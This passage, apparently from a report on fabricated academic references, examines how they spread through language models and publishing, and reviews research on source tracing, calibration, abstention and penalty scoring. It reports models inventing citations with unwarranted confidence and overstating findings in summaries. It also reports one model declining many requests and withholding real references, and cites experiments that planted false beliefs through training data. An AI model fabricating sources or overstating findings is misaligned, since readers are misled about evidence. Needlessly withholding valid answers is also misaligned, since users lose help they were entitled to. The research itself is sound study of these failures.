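All of these records sit outside the model. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to put such a record inside the model. They gave every training document a unique identifier and trained a small model on the text and identifier together, so that it learned to associate the two. Then they trained it on questions whose answers included the identifier of the document that contained the fact.

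On a collection of invented biographies, the model learned to name the right document for facts from its training, and it became only modestly worse at predicting ordinary text. It needed varied versions of each document to do this well, much as models in other experiments needed varied text before they could apply a fact.

The method targets the first step in the spread, where a model composes a reference from likely parts. Developers know every identifier in the training corpus, so a program can immediately reject one that doesn't exist. It can't as easily reject a real identifier attached to the wrong fact. Khalifa's collection was also tiny compared with a real corpus, in which hundreds of documents may state the same fact and some may contradict it. And if a training document contains a false attribution, a source-aware model that repeats it will correctly cite that document.

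A simpler approach is to put a source tag, such as a web domain, in front of each document. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on useful biographies mixed with seven times as much junk. In one setting, the junk reduced the useful knowledge a model stored to about a twentieth of what it was without junk. Adding a tag to the useful documents recovered much of the loss, even without any explanation of what the tag meant.

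Junk in that experiment meant text that seldom repeated, not false text. The model had learned that tagged facts would come up again, so storing them improved its predictions. Together with the earlier experiments on reliability markers and warning notices, this suggests that tagging a source can change how much a model learns from it but doesn't reliably make the model reject its claims.

Tags for whole publications also work poorly for this problem. Most of the fabricated references that auditors count are in papers on respected servers or in peer-reviewed journals, so a publication-level tag would mark them as trustworthy. A useful tag would have to apply to individual references, but a developer who could identify the fabricated ones could delete them instead.

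### Matching an answer to training text

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches a model's training text for passages that match a finished answer. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training text, keeps the most distinctive ones, retrieves some of the documents that contain them, and ranks them by how closely they resemble the whole answer. It searches trillions of tokens in a few seconds, but works only for models, such as Olmo, whose developers have an index of the full training text.

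A match doesn't prove that a document influenced the answer. The same sentence may appear in hundreds of documents, and the tool shows only a few. A model can also produce a common phrase without relying on any particular copy. The developers warn users not to treat the matching documents as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it.

To prove that a document influenced an answer, a researcher would have to retrain the model without it and see whether the answer changed, which is too expensive to do routinely. Tyler Chang and colleagues (2024) used an approximation in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They retrieved sets of training passages using different methods, trained a model briefly on each set, and measured how much the probability of a fact rose. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but the passages found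 by a method that estimates influence raised its probability more. So the text that best matches an answer is often not the text that most influenced it.

Searching a model's training text for a title it cited can be more informative when the search finds nothing. Suppose a model whose training text is fully searchable cites "Circadian Debt in Surgical Teams". If the title appears nowhere in that text, the model must have composed it or taken it from the prompt or a web search. If the title does appear, the model may have copied it or independently put the same likely words together.

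Tools like OLMoTrace don't stop an error from spreading. They could help show whether published fabrications reach later models through training, which is the least documented step in the chain. Developers could also use them to find pages to remove before training the next model. The companies behind the most widely used models have not published the training text that outsiders would need to do this tracing.

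### What publishers and arXiv require

Most publishing rules make authors responsible for their references without saying how to check them. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asks authors to disclose their use of AI when they submit. It also requires humans to make sure quoted material is fully cited, and does not accept AI-generated material as a primary source. Disclosure depends on what authors remember and are willing to admit, and the memory experiments suggest that even honest authors will make some mistakes in what they disclose.

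ArXiv has gone further and now threatens authors with a one-year ban if they submit unchecked model output, including hallucinated references, The Decoder reports. In 2025 its computer science section also stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. The second rule may matter more than it seems, because errors in review articles spread further than errors in ordinary papers. However, peer review often fails to catch these errors.

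A ban deters only people who expect to be caught, and arXiv's moderators let most fabricated references through. It also doesn't deter authors who paste in a false reference by accident. Topaz's team asks for checks that don't rely on deterrence. It wants journals to run automated checks before peer review and to screen papers they have already published. It also wants article records to show the results, and research misconduct databases to add a category for fabricated references.

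### Accurate records of false claims

Even a perfect record of where a claim came from can lead back to a falsehood. The *Cureus* paper's citation of the bixonimania preprint, for example, would have passed both a catalogue check and a check of whether the source supported the claim. A micropublication would have linked the claim to data from a clinical trial with imaginary patients.

A verified origin could even make such a claim more convincing. Anthropic attaches a signed note to image files that Claude produces, using the C2PA industry standard. The signature shows that Claude was involved but not whether the image is accurate. Readers who see a "verified" symbol next to a claim may take it to mean that the claim is accurate.

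This objection rules out using provenance as a test of truth, but it is weaker against using provenance to detect false attributions, because an attribution is itself a claim about origin. If no document called "Circadian Debt in Surgical Teams" exists, a reference to it is false whether or not tired surgeons make more mistakes. If Okafor-Lund's paper contains nothing about prescribing, citing it for the claim that night shifts double prescribing errors is wrong even if the claim is true. Records of origin can settle such cases, provided they lead to the document itself and not just to a catalogue entry.

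Tracking sources can also limit the damage from a false claim that is cited accurately. When *Cureus* retracted its paper, a database with complete links could have listed everything that relied on it, including later papers that never cited the original preprint. Someone would still have to act on the list. When Topaz's team completed its audit, publishers had dealt with hardly any of the affected papers.

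## Whether better-calibrated confidence can stop the spread

Better calibration could stop a false reference before it is written, while a reference checker can work only afterward. If a model could detect which of its references were probably wrong, it could leave them out, and nobody would have a false title to copy.

### Three kinds of confidence

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for sources for 100 claims, and the model internally assigns each source a 60% chance of being right. If 60 of them are right, the model is well calibrated. But it writes all 100 references in the same format, with no sign of doubt, and the student assumes that about 95 are right. The model's internal probability was accurate, but the confidence it stated and the confidence the student took from the text were both too high.

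Some researchers try to make a model's wording match its internal confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that estimates a model's confidence in each statement, adds a matching hedge, and trains the model on the hedged answers. The model should then make the same claims as before, but express more doubt where it is less sure. The reader's confidence is harder to control because it depends on what happens to those hedges after the model writes them.

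### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Developers mostly compare models by accuracy, the share of questions they answer correctly. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave it partial credit, but could still rank it below an answer with invented details.

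*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

They propose telling the model that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen threshold. If the model's answer has a chance q of being right, its expected score is

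q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when q is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version of the argument gives 2 by mistake.) The table applies this to a model deciding whether to name the invented Okafor-Lund paper as a source.

| Chance that the source is right | Expected score, ordinary test | Expected score, errors cost 3 | Best choice when errors cost 3 |
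|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Name it |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 | Abstain |

The right confidence threshold depends on the use. A student looking for ideas might accept a source that is 50% likely to be right, while the editor of a clinical guideline might want 95%. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated in the question. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) instead leaves the penalty out of the question when testing search-equipped products, in order to measure how they behave as sold. It deducts 4 points for an error, which puts the threshold at 80%.

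### Whether models can recognise their own fabrications

A penalty helps only if something in the model distinguishes its good references from its bad ones. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, had six models suggest five titles on each of 200 computer science topics. A web search found no match for 46.8% of GPT-4's titles and 76.7% of those from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. (Rao and colleagues, in their own paper about fabricated references, credit the second figure to the 7-billion-parameter version.)

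Agrawal's team then questioned each model about its own titles. For each title, they asked ten times whether the paper existed and three times, in separate conversations, who had written it. The same model then scored how much the three lists of authors overlapped. A model that has learned a real reference should give the same names each time, whereas one that is making them up will probably give different names.

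The AUC measures how well this worked. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real title gets a better score than a randomly chosen fabricated one, so guessing gives 0.5. For GPT-4, the author questions scored 0.88 and the best version of the direct question scored 0.89. The author questions did better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2, but neither method worked well for the smaller Llama models.

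Asking the model who wrote a work failed to expose a fabrication when the invented title resembled a well-known one. GPT-4 made up a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and, all three times it was asked, credited it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. So the method can miss the fabrications that people find most convincing.

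Some of GPT-4's success may also have come from how the titles looked. Naser trained a simple classifier that uses only the text of a reference, without a catalogue or language model. It scored 0.83 on references from models not included in its training. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different references, but a model could do fairly well at this task without any special access to what it has learned.

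Semantic entropy applies the same idea to any kind of answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask a model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. With p_c for the share of answers in group c, the entropy is

H = −Σ_c p_c · ln p_c

If all ten answers name the same source, H is 0. If five name one source, three name another and two name a third, H is about 1.03. If all ten name different sources, H is 2.30. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average score of 0.79 on the same scale as the AUC. A version that treated every difference in wording as a different answer scored 0.69.

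Later tests have been less encouraging. *GhostCite* asked 13 models which of 100 references from its audit of published papers were valid, and half were not. Even with web search, the models were right only 38% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The one model that beat 50% did so by rejecting nearly everything, including 88% of the valid references. The invalid references had already got past authors and reviewers, so they were probably harder to spot than the raw output that Agrawal's team used.

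The wording of the question matters too. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist. The models went wrong 16.2% of the time when asked whether a concept existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. A request for a source also assumes that there is one, so a model might supply a title that it would have rejected if asked whether the work existed.

### How often models abstain, and what it costs

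*KGHaluBench* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama declined to answer about 31% of the time and was wrong 30% of the time, while Gemma declined less than 3% of the time and was wrong 59% of the time. Declining more often seems to have reduced Llama's wrong answers without reducing its right ones.

But other models in the same test, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined about half of the questions. A model's caution can also vary by task. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of Topaz's requests for biomedical references. It declined only 1.3% of the time in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), which tests whether models invent software packages, while GPT-5.4-mini declined 31.5% of the time.

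Greater knowledge doesn't guarantee more caution. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions in one knowledge test correctly, the highest score at the time, but gave wrong answers to nearly nine in ten of the rest. With 1 point for each correct answer and 3 points deducted for each wrong one, it would have scored about 57 − 3 × 37 = −54 per 100 questions, while a program that always abstained would have scored 0.

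Methods that reduce errors usually also withhold some good answers. Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers. In *PhantomBench*, the models that most often declined to answer questions about invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones.

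The penalty formula can show whether caution is worthwhile. In Topaz's test, Claude Opus 4.8 declined about 52 of every 100 requests, fabricated about 10 references and named a real paper for the other 38. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered, with about 13 fabrications and 87 real papers. With a 3-point penalty for each fabrication, Opus would score about 7 and Sonnet 48. Opus would overtake Sonnet only if the penalty were about 18 points, and both would then score far below a program that never named a source. The comparison is rough, partly because a real paper may not support the claim, but Opus seems to have withheld many real references to avoid a few false ones.

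### Training models to know when to abstain

A better-calibrated model would decline mainly when it was about to be wrong. One way to train for this is to have the model state a confidence p with every answer and reward it according to how accurate p is. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a reward that gives 1 point for a right answer and then subtracts the squared gap between p and the result, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If the answer has a chance q of being right, the expected reward works out as

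q² − (p − q)²

The model scores best on average when its stated confidence, p, equals its chance of being right, q. With a 60% chance of being right, it averages 0.36 by stating 60% and only about 0.24 by stating 95%. The average score when p equals q is q², so getting more answers right still raises the score.

Other researchers train with a fixed penalty for errors. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But a fixed penalty sets a single confidence threshold, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out, so the same model can't suit both the student and the guideline editor. Its method instead trains models to follow a threshold stated in the request.

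Without such training, doubt may have little effect on what a model does. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models under a range of penalties. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, often acknowledged uncertainty in that reasoning but rarely abstained.

These methods need a quick way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is easy in maths but harder for references. A developer could automatically reward any reference that appears in a catalogue, but that would teach the model to name real papers whether or not they supported the claim. Quotation errors could then replace fabricated references. A better reward would require checking what each paper found.

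### Whether a hedge survives

A chatbot could write, "I think this was Okafor-Lund, but I'm not certain the paper exists," and a student can then paste the reference into an essay without the caveat. Abstention prevents this more reliably than a hedge because it leaves the student nothing to paste, although the student can ask again. If a model declined half the time and each attempt were independent, three attempts would produce at least one reference seven times out of eight.

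Hedges about a finding can disappear when a model summarises the paper. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions broader than the research supported. A summary might turn "the drug helped these patients" into "the drug helps patients". Inaccurate conclusions appeared in up to 73% of cases, according to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reports that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times as likely as human experts to oversimplify.

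The chatbots overgeneralised twice as often when asked to be accurate as when asked for a simple summary. Newer versions also did worse than older ones. But all ten models came out before April 2025, so the rates and the trend may not hold for the models of late 2026.

When people cite statistics, they add hedges almost as often as they drop them, at least in the irrigation literature. These chatbot summaries erred much more often by overstating claims than by understating them. If people commonly rely on such summaries when citing papers, transmutation could become more frequent.

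A hedge that survives helps only if it affects the reader. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its usual explanations. Their judgments improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. So stated uncertainty can influence people who read the answer itself. People are worse at keeping a warning in mind. In one of the memory experiments, belief in false headlines recovered within two weeks.

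*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) found that laypeople, scientists and language models differ in how they interpret unhedged statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which don't say how many people they apply to. A scientist may therefore leave out a qualification that other scientists would infer, while a lay reader or a chatbot interprets the sentence more broadly.

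Models that read retrieved pages vary in how much they respond to a source's stated reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong hint in multiple-choice questions and described its source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma adopted the wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the stated reliability was 20% and 58.6% of the time when it was 90%, while GPT-5.4's rate rose only from 7.4% to 9.6%. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), hints made Gemma and Qwen models more likely to choose the suggested answer even when the prompt said that the source was never right. A "may" on a web page is a much weaker signal than a stated percentage, so it could easily have no effect on a search tool's answer.

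### Whether hedges in training text reach the model

Hedges in training text affect how often a model hedges, but the model may learn hedging as a feature of a genre without linking it to what is uncertain. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small models without post-training. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia, where writers rarely hedge, almost never expressed doubt, even about impossible events. A model trained on classical Chinese texts hedged more on familiar subjects (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%). However, the test used only a few dozen questions, and its models are far smaller than commercial ones, which also learn to hedge in post-training.

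It is unclear whether a model trained on "Okafor-Lund *may* have reported this" would later treat that attribution as doubtful, because the nearest evidence is mixed. Slocum and colleagues found that notices labelling a document as false did little to stop models from treating plausible claims as true. But *Taken out of context* (2023) trained models on conflicting statements about a chatbot from two news sources, along with other examples that showed which source was usually right. The models learned to give the more reliable source's answer. This may have worked better than the notices because the examples repeatedly demonstrated which source was reliable, whereas a notice or hedge only asserts that a claim is false or doubtful.

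### Stopping errors before anyone copies them

Abstention has an advantage over later remedies because it works before copying starts. If it cut a model's fabrications from 20 to 5 per 100 requests and nothing else changed, the number later published, copied and indexed would also fall by three quarters. A hedge, by contrast, has to survive every step. If each rewriting preserved 70% of hedges, only 17% would remain after five.

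Better calibration helps most with fabricated references, which are probably mostly invented rather than copied. Quotation errors would be harder to prevent. If a model cites a real, famous paper for a claim that isn't in it, asking who wrote the paper will produce the same correct names every time. Asking repeatedly which paper supports the claim might reveal doubt, but not if the model gives the same paper every time. Better calibration also doesn't affect the errors people make without using a model.

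### Errors that a model has learned

Self-questioning also fails when a model has learned the error from its training text. *TruthfulQA* (2021) calls false answers that models pick up from human writing "imitative falsehoods", and argues that making models larger won't by itself remove them. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy, which detects answers that vary arbitrarily, is not suited to consistent errors learned from training data.

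Suppose hundreds of papers copy the invented reference "Circadian Debt in Surgical Teams" and a later model learns it. If asked for a source ten times, the model could give the same title and author each time, so its answers would have an entropy of 0, as they would for a real paper. Even a partly learned error could pass a consistency check, because consistency is only a rough guide to whether a reference is real. In Naser's audit, 11% of the references that a model gave at least twice in response to the same prompt failed verification.

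Asking such a model to search its own knowledge for errors doesn't help much. Slocum's team told models they had recently been trained on false information and asked what it was. The models struggled to identify it from a single question, although several rounds of questioning by a second model helped. They often named the planted fact when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs, but that was because the training documents had described the fact as surprising. Papers that copy a false reference don't describe it that way.

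If its training text makes the model 95% confident in the title "Circadian Debt", a penalty for errors wouldn't stop it from naming the paper unless the penalty were severe enough to require more than 95% confidence. A catalogue search could still show that the title is false, unless the catalogue had already created a stub record from copied citations.
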